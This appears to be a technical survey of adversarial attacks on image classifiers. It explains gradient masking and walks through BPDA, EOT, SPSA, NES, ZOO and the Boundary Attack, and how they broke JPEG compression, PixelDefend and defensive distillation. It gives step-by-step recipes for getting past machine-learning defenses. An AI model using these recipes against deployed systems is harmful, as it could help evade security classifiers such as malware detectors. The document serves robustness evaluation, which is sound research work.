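# Gradient-Free and Decision-Based Attacks on Defenses with Unusable Gradients

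## How gradient attacks work and why some defenses stop them

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. People often would not notice the change. Adversarial examples matter for security, since an attacker may want to get a malicious program past a malware detector, and for measuring how badly a system can fail. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a million random trials will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs one time in a billion, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

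Researchers have proposed many defenses, and others soon broke most of them. A common flaw is gradient masking, in which the model still has adversarial examples but its gradients (the derivatives of its output with respect to each pixel) are useless for finding them. The standard attacks follow those gradients, so they fail, and the model appears robust. Gradient-free attacks, which use only the model's outputs, can expose the flaw.

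The perturbation budget, written ε, is the stated limit on how much an attacker may change an input. Most work on images measures the change in the ℓ∞ norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes this norm as the largest change to any single coordinate, with no limit on how many coordinates change. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, ε = 8 lets an attacker move each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 in either direction. That is a common budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes, evaluators often use a smaller budget, such as 2. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack.

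### Projected gradient descent

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a number that measures how close the model is to a mistake, and a convenient one is the margin loss. A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest. If y is the true class and z_j(x) is the logit for class j on image x, the margin loss is

J(x) = z_y(x) − max z_j(x), with the maximum over all classes j other than y.

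This is the true class's score minus the best of the other scores. It is positive while the model is right and negative once the model is wrong, so the attacker wants to push it below zero. Each step of PGD turns the current image x into a new image x′:

x′ = Π[ x − α · sign(∇J(x)) ]

The gradient ∇J(x) gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the margin. Taking its sign keeps the direction and discards the size. The attacker then moves every pixel by a fixed step α in the opposite direction, which lowers the margin. The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. Suppose a pixel starts at 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2. Four downward steps bring it to 112, and the projection keeps it there if a fifth step would lower it further. *Towards Deep Learning Models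 Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD the usual test, starts from a random point inside the allowed range and may repeat the run from other random points in case one gets stuck.

Their version raises the cross-entropy loss, which training normally minimises, instead of lowering the margin. Cross-entropy is computed from probabilities, which the model obtains by exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to one. When the model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero, and limited numerical precision can round it to exactly zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to choose each step, so it does not move when the gradient is zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this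 on a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient vanished in almost every coordinate. They divided all its logits by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, and PGD on the cross-entropy became far more effective.

Carlini and Wagner had earlier compared seven attack objectives and found that cross-entropy performed worst and a margin on the logits was among the best. However, Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle mask the margin's gradient too.

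### Levels of access

Which attacks are possible depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, and so can compute gradients and run PGD. An attacker who can only submit inputs, but sees the score or probability of each class, can run a score-based attack. If the system returns only its predicted label, the attacker is limited to a decision-based (or hard-label) attack. A query is one evaluation of the complete defended model on one input. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at ε = 8 take 100 to 1,000 iterations, and that black-box attacks needing over 100,000 queries are not unusual.

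These levels are nested. An attacker with the weights can run the model and read its scores, and an attacker with the scores can see which label scores highest. Each attacker can therefore use every attack available at the weaker levels, so the best attack at a weaker level can never beat the best attack at a stronger one.

That argument holds for the best possible attack, but evaluators run a particular one, usually PGD. Extending the argument to PGD depends on evidence about how well gradients guide the search. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will do significantly better, though they grant that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. If they are right, a score-based attack that estimates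 the gradient from output differences should find fewer adversarial examples, because its estimate is less accurate. It may still succeed on a few inputs where PGD fails. If it does so on many, the gradients are probably unreliable, which is why evaluators run a gradient-free attack as a cross-check.

### Three causes of unusable gradients

The best-known study of how gradients fail is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). They examined nine defenses from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh in part, each under the threat model its designers had stated. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for unusable gradients that a defense's design necessarily produces,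 and they identify three causes.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some step of the computation has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 (on a scale from 0 to 1) becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit. The derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so PGD has no direction to follow. Shattering can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of voting and adversarial machine learning, describes trained networks that returned zero gradients because they were so confident that floating-point arithmetic broke down. Modifying the loss got around the problem.

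**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that make random choices each time they run. One such defense resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size, then randomly pads it with zeros to a width of 331 pixels before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size and padding can be a poor guide to the next. The designers' strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of size and padding combinations, reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images that the model had originally classified correctly.

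**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defense feeds the output of one computation into the next many times. PixelDefend, for instance, uses a generative model of images to adjust an input pixel by pixel towards something more probable before classifying it. Differentiating through that loop means multiplying many derivatives together, and the product shrinks towards zero if most of them are below one in size or grows very large if most are above one.

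Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms that an evaluator can look for without knowing the cause. These include a single large gradient step beating many small ones, random sampling within the budget finding adversarial examples that PGD misses, attacks not succeeding more often as the budget grows, and attacks falling short of complete success when there is no limit. Success should be complete without a limit because a budget of half the pixel range already lets an attacker turn any picture into the same uniform grey. If a model still scores above chance at that budget, the attack was too weak. Designers of defenses still use these checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies them to a new defense module, on the stated expectation that white-box attacks are stronger than black-box ones unless the gradients are unreliable.

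The problem persists. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defenses that clean an image by compressing it, and in one variant replaces the gradient of one compression model with random noise. The results were comparable, which suggests that the true gradient contributed little and that the apparent robustness came from gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work by Kassis and colleagues showing that pipelines that purify images with a diffusion model return incorrect gradients.

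### BPDA and EOT

An evaluator who has the weights can often approximate the missing gradient instead of using a gradient-free attack. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for defenses with steps that have no useful derivative. If a defense applies a preprocessing step g before a classifier f, the evaluator runs the real g in the forward pass, so the model's output is correct, and replaces g with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. Many defenses are meant to leave a clean image almost unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x, and the approximation can be the identity function. The gradient of f(g(x)) is then roughly the gradient of f at the point g(x). For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp. On a model without adversarial training, their attack reduced accuracy to 0% at ε of about 8, while the designers'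 own attack had left 50% on the same kind of model. Because the approximate gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA usually needs more iterations. Using the approximation in the forward pass as well made the attack far weaker, and completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a way to attack defenses that use randomness. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to make adversarial examples that survive changes of angle and viewpoint. The attacker optimises the average of f(t(x)) over random transformations t. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker samples several transformations, computes a gradient for each and takes the mean. Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples per step were enough against a defense that randomly switches off neurons. Against random resizing and padding,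 EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. That defense's designers had called an attack over a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible". Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the randomness to one value, because an attack that fails even then has some other fault.

Both methods remain in use. *DRIFT* (2025) combines them to evaluate a new defense and also checks the gradient directly. It measures how the loss changes over a very small step each way along random directions around each image, then compares that slope with the one the gradient predicts. The mismatch was small, which suggests that the gradient is accurate at each image. However, an accurate gradient can still predict the loss poorly across the whole distance ε, for instance when the loss surface is jagged.

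BPDA also depends on the evaluator choosing a good differentiable approximation, and a poor one may make the attack fail even if the defense is not robust. Gradient-free attacks avoid that choice. SPSA, for example, estimates a gradient from the outputs of the complete defended model, without differentiating any part of it.

### Adversarial risk and obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give a precise name to the gap that all of this opens up. They define adversarial risk as the average, over the data, of the worst loss that any allowed change can cause:

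L = average over (x, y) of [ the largest loss on any x′ within ε of x ]

Nobody can compute this exactly for an ordinary network, because the search for the largest loss is intractable. What a paper reports is a substitute, the average loss on the particular inputs that some attack f has produced:

L̂(f) = average over (x, y) of [ the loss on f(x) ]

A model's obscurity to an attack f is L − L̂(f), its true adversarial risk minus the risk measured with f. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, each risk is one minus the corresponding accuracy, so obscurity is the measured robust accuracy minus the true robust accuracy. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that f does not find.

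Obscurity is relative to an attack, and masking is only one source of it. Uesato and colleagues show this with a denoising network that had won a public competition for defenses. In what they called a white-box test, its designers built adversarial examples on the undefended classifier and passed them to the defended one, which kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 2. But the denoiser is fully differentiable, and when Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. The obscurity to the original attack was therefore 75 percentage points. This figure is exact because accuracy cannot go below 0%, but in general a stronger attack gives only a minimum for the obscurity to a weaker one.

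Any attack, gradient-based or not, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Anyone can verify an adversarial example by checking that it lies within the budget and that the model misclassifies it, but a failed search does not prove that none exists, because the attack tries only a few points in an enormous set. The loss it reaches is at most the largest loss in the set, so the estimated loss L̂(f) is at most the true loss L, and the measured robust accuracy is at least the true robust accuracy. Ordinary test accuracy is as likely to be too high as too low, and its error shrinks as the test set grows, but adding test images does not correct the overestimate from a weak attack.

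Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and stronger attacks can lower it. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 8, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single gradient step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. A thirty-step attack with a margin loss left 46.8%, slightly more than the twenty-step attack with cross-entropy, so the loss that gives the stronger attack can vary between comparisons.

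Two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images, so Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy, the combined accuracy can be anywhere from 0% to 50%. It is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, at least as tight as the bound from either attack alone. Adding another attack of any kind can lower the combined accuracy but cannot raise it.

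A lower bound on robustness requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but as of 2019 proof methods generally worked only on networks designed for them, and they could often certify far less robustness than the best unproven defenses appeared to have.

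## Estimating the gradient from outputs: SPSA against JPEG compression and PixelDefend

A score-based attack can approximate a classifier's gradient by changing the input slightly and dividing the change in output by the change in input, whether or not the classifier's own gradients are usable. Doing this for one input value at a time takes many evaluations. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of one common ImageNet classifier, contains 268,203 values, and each requires two evaluations. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method that James Spall published in 1992, changes all the values together. Uesato and colleagues turned it into an attack on image classifiers and used it to break two defenses with unusable gradients, JPEG compression and PixelDefend.

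### The attack step by step

The attacker wants to lower the margin loss, which is negative when the model is wrong. Call it f. To compute f, the attacker runs the complete defended model, including any preprocessing, and reads its scores. The attack also needs the original image x₀ with its D values, the budget ε, a probe size δ, a step size α and a number n of random directions. It starts from a random image x within the budget and repeats these steps:

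1. Draw n random directions. Each direction v is a list of D signs, +1 or −1, chosen by fair coin flips.
2. For each direction, evaluate f(x + δv) and f(x − δv). The first image has every value shifted up or down by δ according to the signs, and the second has every value shifted the opposite way.
3. Compute the estimate g = v⁻¹ · [f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / 2δ, where v⁻¹ lists the reciprocals of the entries of v. The reciprocal of 1 is 1 and that of −1 is −1, so v⁻¹ is the same as v.
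4. Average the n estimates to get ĝ.
5. Take a step against the estimate: x′ = x − αĝ.
6. Project x′ back to the nearest image within ε of x₀.

Steps 5 and 6 are PGD with ĝ in place of the true gradient. The probe images in step 2 may lie slightly outside the budget because the attacker only uses them to measure slopes, and only the final image has to stay within it.

Uesato and colleagues replaced the plain step with Adam, an optimiser that divides each coordinate's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. They set δ to 0.01, Adam's learning rate to 0.01 and n to 8,192, and ran at most 100 rounds, stopping early once the margin fell below −5. In Torchattacks, an attack library with an SPSA implementation, pixel values are expected to lie between 0 and 1, so a δ of 0.01 is about 2.5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

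A bug report on GitHub, *TensorFlow Implementation of SPSA seems to calculate gradient incorrectly*, pointed out that the released code produced gradient estimates 100 times too small. The developers first planned to correct the learning rate to match, then realised that the error had not affected the attack, because Adam's updates don't depend on the overall size of the gradient.

### Why all the pixels can move at once

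A single direction changes every pixel at once, so it cannot show which pixel caused the change in the loss. The method works because the other pixels' contributions to each pixel's gradient estimate average out over many directions.

For a small δ, the change in the loss is roughly the sum of each value's slope multiplied by its shift. If g₁ to g_D are the true slopes, then

[f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / 2δ ≈ g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + g_Dv_D

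Multiplying this by vᵢ gives the estimate for value i. Since vᵢ · vᵢ = 1, the term for value i becomes gᵢ. Every other term becomes gⱼvⱼvᵢ, and because vⱼvᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, these terms average to zero.

Suppose an image had only two values, with slopes 3 and −1. Along the direction (+1, +1), the combined slope is 2, so the estimate is (2, 2), which has the wrong sign for the second value. Along (+1, −1), the combined slope is 4 and the estimate is (4, −4). The average of the two estimates is (3, −1), the true gradient.

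A real image has far too many directions to try them all, so some noise remains. If the loss is locally linear and all the slopes are the same size, the noise in each coordinate is about √(D/n) times as large as the slope. A CIFAR-10 image has D = 3,072 values, so with n = 8,192 directions the noise is about 0.6 times the slope and the estimate has the right sign for about 95% of the values. The larger photograph has 268,203 values, so with the same number of directions the noise is nearly six times the slope and only about 57% of the signs are right.

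If an attacker moves every value by the same amount according to its estimated sign, 57% of the moves lower the loss and 43% raise it, so the step makes about 14% of the progress that the exact gradient would allow. The attacker can compensate by taking more steps, but a small n can make the attack too slow to succeed within its allotted rounds.

### Two other estimators: NES and ZOO

Natural evolution strategies (NES) also changes every pixel at once, but draws each shift from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution instead of flipping a coin. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used NES to attack classifiers that return only scores. For each random direction u, the attack evaluates the model at x + σu and x − σu, where σ plays the role of δ, and multiplies the difference by u. A single evaluation would add a term equal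 to the current score multiplied by u and divided by σ. Because σ is 0.001, this term is 1,000 times the score multiplied by u, and it contains no information about the slope. In a mirrored pair, these terms cancel.

SPSA divides by the direction and NES multiplies by it, which gives the same result when every entry is ±1. With Gaussian directions the results are very different, because many entries are close to zero and dividing by them would produce enormous values. Uesato and colleagues use ±1 directions because Spall's method requires the reciprocals of the entries to have a finite mean and variance.

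Ilyas and colleagues studied attackers who pay for each query, so they used only 50 samples per gradient estimate, then took a PGD step using the estimate's sign. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier, with perturbations limited to 5% of the pixel range, the attack made the model output a randomly chosen wrong class for 99.2% of the images, using a median of 11,550 queries per image. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks using few queries tend to need larger perturbations. An evaluator testing a defense will usually use more queries to get a stronger attack.

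Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the slope for one value at a time. It moves the value up and down by 0.0001 and divides the difference in the loss by 0.0002. The estimate has very little error, but a full gradient for the 299-pixel photograph would take 536,406 evaluations. SPSA needs two evaluations per direction whatever the size of the image, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out.

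Chen and colleagues therefore choose 128 values at random in each round, estimate the slopes for those values and update only them. To save work on large images, they search for a small pattern, such as 32 by 32 pixels, enlarge it to cover the image, and concentrate on regions where earlier changes were large, usually around the main object. They argue that a rough gradient is good enough, since some successful attacks use only the gradient's sign.

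Uesato and colleagues compared the three estimators on an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using 100 ImageNet images and ε = 2. The model classified 75% of the unaltered images correctly. Each attack ran for up to 300 rounds. The batch size is the number of finite-difference estimates per round. The table gives the model's accuracy after each attack.

| Batch size | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
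|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES perform practically the same, since a difference of one percentage point is a single image. ZOO is much weaker at every batch size, though Uesato and colleagues ran it without the two shortcuts for large images. At a batch size of 256, 300 rounds give ZOO at most 76,800 single-value estimates, so it would leave about half or more of the 150,528 values in a normal ResNet-50 input untouched. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, all three attacks reduced an undefended model's accuracy to 0%.

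### Weak settings

SPSA with a batch of 256 left the undefended ResNet-50 with 29% accuracy at ε = 2, although its true robust accuracy was 0%. An evaluator who got 29% with that setting on a new defense could easily mistake the attack's weakness for robustness. Running the same attack on an undefended model first would show that the attack is too weak.

Library defaults make this mistake easy. Torchattacks runs one round with 128 directions by default, while the original experiments used up to 100 rounds with 8,192 directions each. In the first round, Adam moves each value by about the learning rate, which is 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. The default attack therefore uses less than a third of a budget of 8. Uesato and colleagues released their code in CleverHans, whose documentation, *attacks module*, also gives a default of 128 samples per update. CleverHans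 counts evaluated images, whereas the published algorithm counts directions, each of which takes two evaluations. Two evaluators who both report 128 samples may therefore have run attacks of different strength.

Early stopping also affects the result. According to CleverHans, an attack that does not stop when it succeeds can return to an image that the model classifies correctly, and the evaluator then records a failure. Stopping as soon as the margin is negative avoids this.

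Later papers have used a wide range of SPSA settings. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) ran SPSA for 100 rounds with 128 samples and measured 56.59% accuracy on its CIFAR-10 defense. Square Attack, another gradient-free attack, lowered accuracy to 53.62%, so SPSA overestimated the model's robustness by at least 2.97 percentage points.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) ran SPSA with only 16 samples. SPSA was weaker than PGD on most of its models, which the paper takes as confirmation that the gradients are not masked. The images have 784 values, so by the estimate above the noise is about seven times the slope and only 56% of the signs are right. An attack that noisy would probably lose to PGD even if PGD were partly masked, so the result is weak evidence against masking. The paper also reports masking in one type of model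 built on a Laplace kernel, where SPSA beat PGD. The small number of samples strengthens that finding, because an attack with such a poor gradient estimate should not beat a working PGD.

### What a finite step can detect

SPSA and NES can succeed against a defense whose true gradient is zero because they use finite differences, which compare the function's values at two points some distance apart. The true gradient describes the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of a point, so a more accurate estimate of it would not help.

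Take a function r that rounds a number to the nearest 10, and suppose x = 23. Then r(23) = 20, and since the numbers just above and below 23 also round to 20, the derivative is 0. A finite difference gives a different answer if its step is large enough to cross 25, where r jumps from 20 to 30:

| Step h | r(23 + h) | r(23 − h) | Estimate: difference ÷ 2h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r(24) = 20 | r(22) = 20 | 0 |
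| 3 | r(26) = 30 | r(20) = 20 | 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67 |
| 5 | r(28) = 30 | r(18) = 20 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 |

Over a long distance, r rises by 10 for every 10 that x rises, so its overall slope is 1. A step of 1 misses the rise, a step of 3 detects it but overestimates the slope, and a step of 5 gives a slope of exactly 1.

This happens because a finite difference is the exact derivative of a smoother function, the average of r over the interval from x − h to x + h. For h = 5 and x = 23, the interval runs from 18 to 28. The 70% of it below 25 rounds to 20, and the other 30% rounds to 30, so the average is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 23. The same calculation at any other x gives x, so averaging turns the staircase into a straight line with slope 1. With h = 3, the average is still uneven, and its slope at 23 is 1.67.

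The same result holds for functions of many variables, and Ilyas and colleagues give the derivation for NES. Instead of the loss F at the image x, consider its average over a cloud of images scattered around x:

F̄(x) = average of F(x + σu) over Gaussian u

This average is an integral of F multiplied by the density of the cloud. When x changes, the cloud moves and F stays the same, so the derivative applies only to the density, for which there is an exact formula. The result is

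∇F̄(x) = average of u · F(x + σu) / σ

The right-hand side contains values of F but no derivatives, so an attacker can estimate the gradient of the smoothed function F̄ by sampling, even when F is a staircase. For the ±1 directions of SPSA, a similar result holds for each pixel value. On average, the estimate for one value is the slope of the loss after averaging over a window from −δ to +δ in that value and over random shifts of either −δ or +δ in each of the others.

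The size of the probe therefore determines what the attack can detect. ZOO's step of 0.0001 is about 0.03 on the 0 to 255 scale, so it will almost always have no effect if a defense begins by rounding pixel values to whole numbers. SPSA's δ of 0.01 is 100 times larger. A larger probe blurs details of the loss smaller than itself, so a small pocket of adversarial examples can disappear in the average. It cannot produce a false success, though, because the evaluator checks the final image on the real model.

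Smoothing makes it possible to estimate a gradient even when the model returns only labels. Ilyas and colleagues average the target label's rank over 50 slightly altered copies of the image, and NES uses that average as a score to estimate the gradient. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, but the median image took 2.7 million queries.

### JPEG compression

Chuan Guo and co-authors proposed defending classifiers by transforming each image before classification to try to remove the attacker's changes. JPEG compression was one of the weaker transformations they suggested. Uesato and colleagues chose it as an especially clear example of how a standard evaluation can go wrong.

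JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the amount of each pattern. As in the example above, the rounding makes the exact derivative zero almost everywhere, so PGD on the complete model has no useful gradient.

Guo and co-authors instead used transfer attacks, building adversarial images against the undefended classifier and testing them on the defended one. Uesato and colleagues repeated this on ImageNet at ε = 2, using a strong PGD attack and JPEG compression at quality 75. The undefended model had 0% accuracy and the defended one 15%, so compression appeared to make the model somewhat robust.

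The transfer attack did not properly test that claim because it searched for images that fool a different model. Compression alters the fine patterns those images depend on, so some of them stop working. Running the attack for longer would only find better images for the wrong model. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether an evaluation would find adversarial examples if they existed, and here the answer was no for both PGD and the transfer attack.

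SPSA evaluates the complete model, including compression, and needs no derivative of the rounding. It shifts every pixel in a block at once, which moves many of the pattern amounts, some past a rounding threshold, and so changes the classifier's scores. SPSA reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%, so the apparent 15% was entirely due to the weakness of the earlier attack. Athalye and colleagues also broke JPEG compression, using BPDA with the identity function in place of the compression step. They limited the root-mean-square change to the image instead of the largest change to any pixel, so their figures are not directly comparable.

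The JPEG compression result is modest in one respect, because the defense left only 15% accuracy under a transfer attack and few evaluators would have trusted it. PixelDefend had looked much stronger.

### PixelDefend

Yang Song and co-authors designed PixelDefend around a PixelCNN, a neural network that estimates how probable an image is. They argued that the network assigns low probability to most adversarial examples. A defense could therefore reject improbable images, but PixelDefend instead changes each image to make it more probable before it is classified.

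Uesato and colleagues first tested the underlying idea with a detector that rejected improbable images. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of natural images, it caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples. They then ran PGD on the margin loss plus a penalty for low probability. The detector caught none of the new examples, which on the whole had higher probabilities than natural images. Adversarial examples can thus be as probable as natural images under the PixelCNN, so there is no general reason to expect that making an image more probable will stop it from being adversarial.

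PixelDefend itself was harder to attack. It searches for the most probable image within a set distance of its input. Uesato and colleagues tested a version with a distance of 16 against an attacker with a budget of 8, so the defense could change each value by twice as much as the attacker could. Song and co-authors considered attacking the complete system impractical because its gradients vanish. Their other attack again transferred adversarial examples from the undefended classifier. In the replication by Uesato and colleagues, the strongest transfer attack, a single gradient step, left PixelDefend with 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

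SPSA reduced this to about 10%. It needs only the classifier's output after the search, so the length of the search doesn't affect how the method works. But SPSA has to repeat the search for every probe image, which took so much computation that Uesato and colleagues attacked only 100 images instead of the 1,000 they used elsewhere.

The 10% figure comes from 100 randomly chosen images, so the figure for the whole test set could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. It also applies to Uesato and colleagues' own version of the defense rather than the original. The original adjusts pixels one at a time and runs the PixelCNN for each, so attacking it would have needed even more computation. Uesato and colleagues replaced this with gradient descent on the image's probability. Song and co-authors had reported that gradient descent made images less probable, but Uesato and colleagues got it to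 work by treating pixel values as continuous.

Athalye and colleagues independently found a similar result when they attacked PixelDefend with BPDA, measuring 9% accuracy over the whole CIFAR-10 test set at essentially the same budget. They too had to replace a component, and used a later version of the PixelCNN that had trained weights available. Their starting point was the designers' claim of 46% accuracy, while the replication by Uesato and colleagues began at 75%. The size of the drop therefore depends on the set-up, but both attacks ended close to 10%.

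The agreement is useful because the two attacks can fail for different reasons. BPDA fails if its stand-in for the defense gives misleading gradients, and SPSA fails if it has too few samples to find a good direction. Two unrelated faults are unlikely to stop both attacks at almost the same accuracy. Both figures are still upper bounds, and Uesato and colleagues say that a search using more computation might find further adversarial examples. They describe the amount of computation needed to run PixelDefend as a form of obscurity in itself.

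Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack down does not make a model more robust, even if the attack takes ten seconds instead of one. They also tried PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier, and the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone.

### Defenses that did not need SPSA

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA only against defenses that gave them no usable gradient. Plain PGD reduced the competition-winning denoiser's accuracy to 0%, and SPSA would have needed far more computation without lowering it further.

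Against random resizing and padding they used a form of EOT with a single random draw per step, which reduced accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 2 from 36% to about 1%. Spall's method, SPSA, is supposed to cope with noisy functions, but it divides the difference between two outputs by 2δ, so with δ = 0.01 it multiplies any random variation in a randomised model's outputs by 50. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that randomised models were the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks failed, even though SPSA had by then broken many other defenses.

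## Using only the predicted label: the Boundary Attack against defensive distillation

A defense can make a model's scores as uninformative as its gradients, leaving SPSA with no useful signal. The defense has less freedom to change the predicted label, because a classifier that returns wrong labels is useless. In 2017, Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge published the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. They tested it on defensive distillation, an early and well-known defense.

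### Defensive distillation

The last layer of a classifier, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. It can include a temperature T, which divides every logit first:

F_i(x) = e^(z_i(x)/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j(x)/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer to equal, and lowering it brings the largest probability closer to 1.

Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors had used a high temperature to compress networks, by training a small network on the probabilities that a large one produced. They called this distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defense:

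1. Train a network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run it on the training images and record the probabilities it gives for each.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the same images, also at temperature T, with the recorded probabilities as its targets.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than a label. A handwritten 7 that resembles a 1 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, and a network trained on those numbers is not trained to be certain about the image. Papernot and colleagues expected the second network's output to change more smoothly around each training image. Their attack tried to make the network output a chosen wrong class. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and from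 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They also reported that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

Much of that shrinkage comes from step 4. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the example of a network trained at T = 100. Its logits are divided by 100 before the softmax, so it learns to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual. When the temperature goes back to 1, the softmax receives these larger logits undivided.

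Suppose an ordinary network gives the true class a logit 3 higher than its only serious rival, and so a probability of about 0.95. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the gap between the two logits is equal in size to the rival's probability, about 0.05, and the gradient that PGD uses is proportional to this slope. In the distilled network the gap is 300, so the rival's probability is e⁻³⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻¹³⁰. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the slope to zero, and the gradient with respect to every pixel is zero too.

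Papernot and colleagues derived a formula in which the probabilities become less sensitive to the input as T rises. The formula holds the logits fixed, but training at a high temperature makes them grow. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves their order unchanged, so step 4 cannot change any predicted label. Any real gain in robustness would have to come from the training in step 3.

Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation before the Boundary Attack. Their *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) found that a distilled network was no more secure than a standard one. Gradient attacks on the logits, the inputs to the final softmax, brought the attack success rate back to almost 100%.

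### The Boundary Attack step by step

PGD starts at the original image and moves away from it until the label changes. The Boundary Attack works in the opposite direction. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, however different from the original, and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, measure distance in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The attack runs as follows:

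1. Draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 255, and repeat until the model mislabels the resulting noise. To make the model output a particular wrong class, start instead from a real image of that class.
2. Draw a random step whose length is a fraction δ of the current distance to the original.
3. Adjust the step so that it ends at the same distance from the original as it began. The image has now moved sideways, along a sphere centred on the original.
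4. Query the model. If the label is now correct, discard the step and return to step 2.
5. If the label is still wrong, move towards the original by a fraction ε of the distance, and query again. (This ε is a step size and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.)
6. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise go back to the image before step 2.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Close to the decision boundary, the surface that separates correct from incorrect labels, about half of all sideways steps should keep the label wrong if the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step. If far fewer than half do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack reduces their size, δ. If the share is near half or above it, the attack increases δ. It also reduces ε, the size of the steps towards the original image, when too few of those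 steps succeed, and increases it when too many do. The boundary usually looks flatter as the adversarial image approaches the original, so ε has to shrink, and the attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

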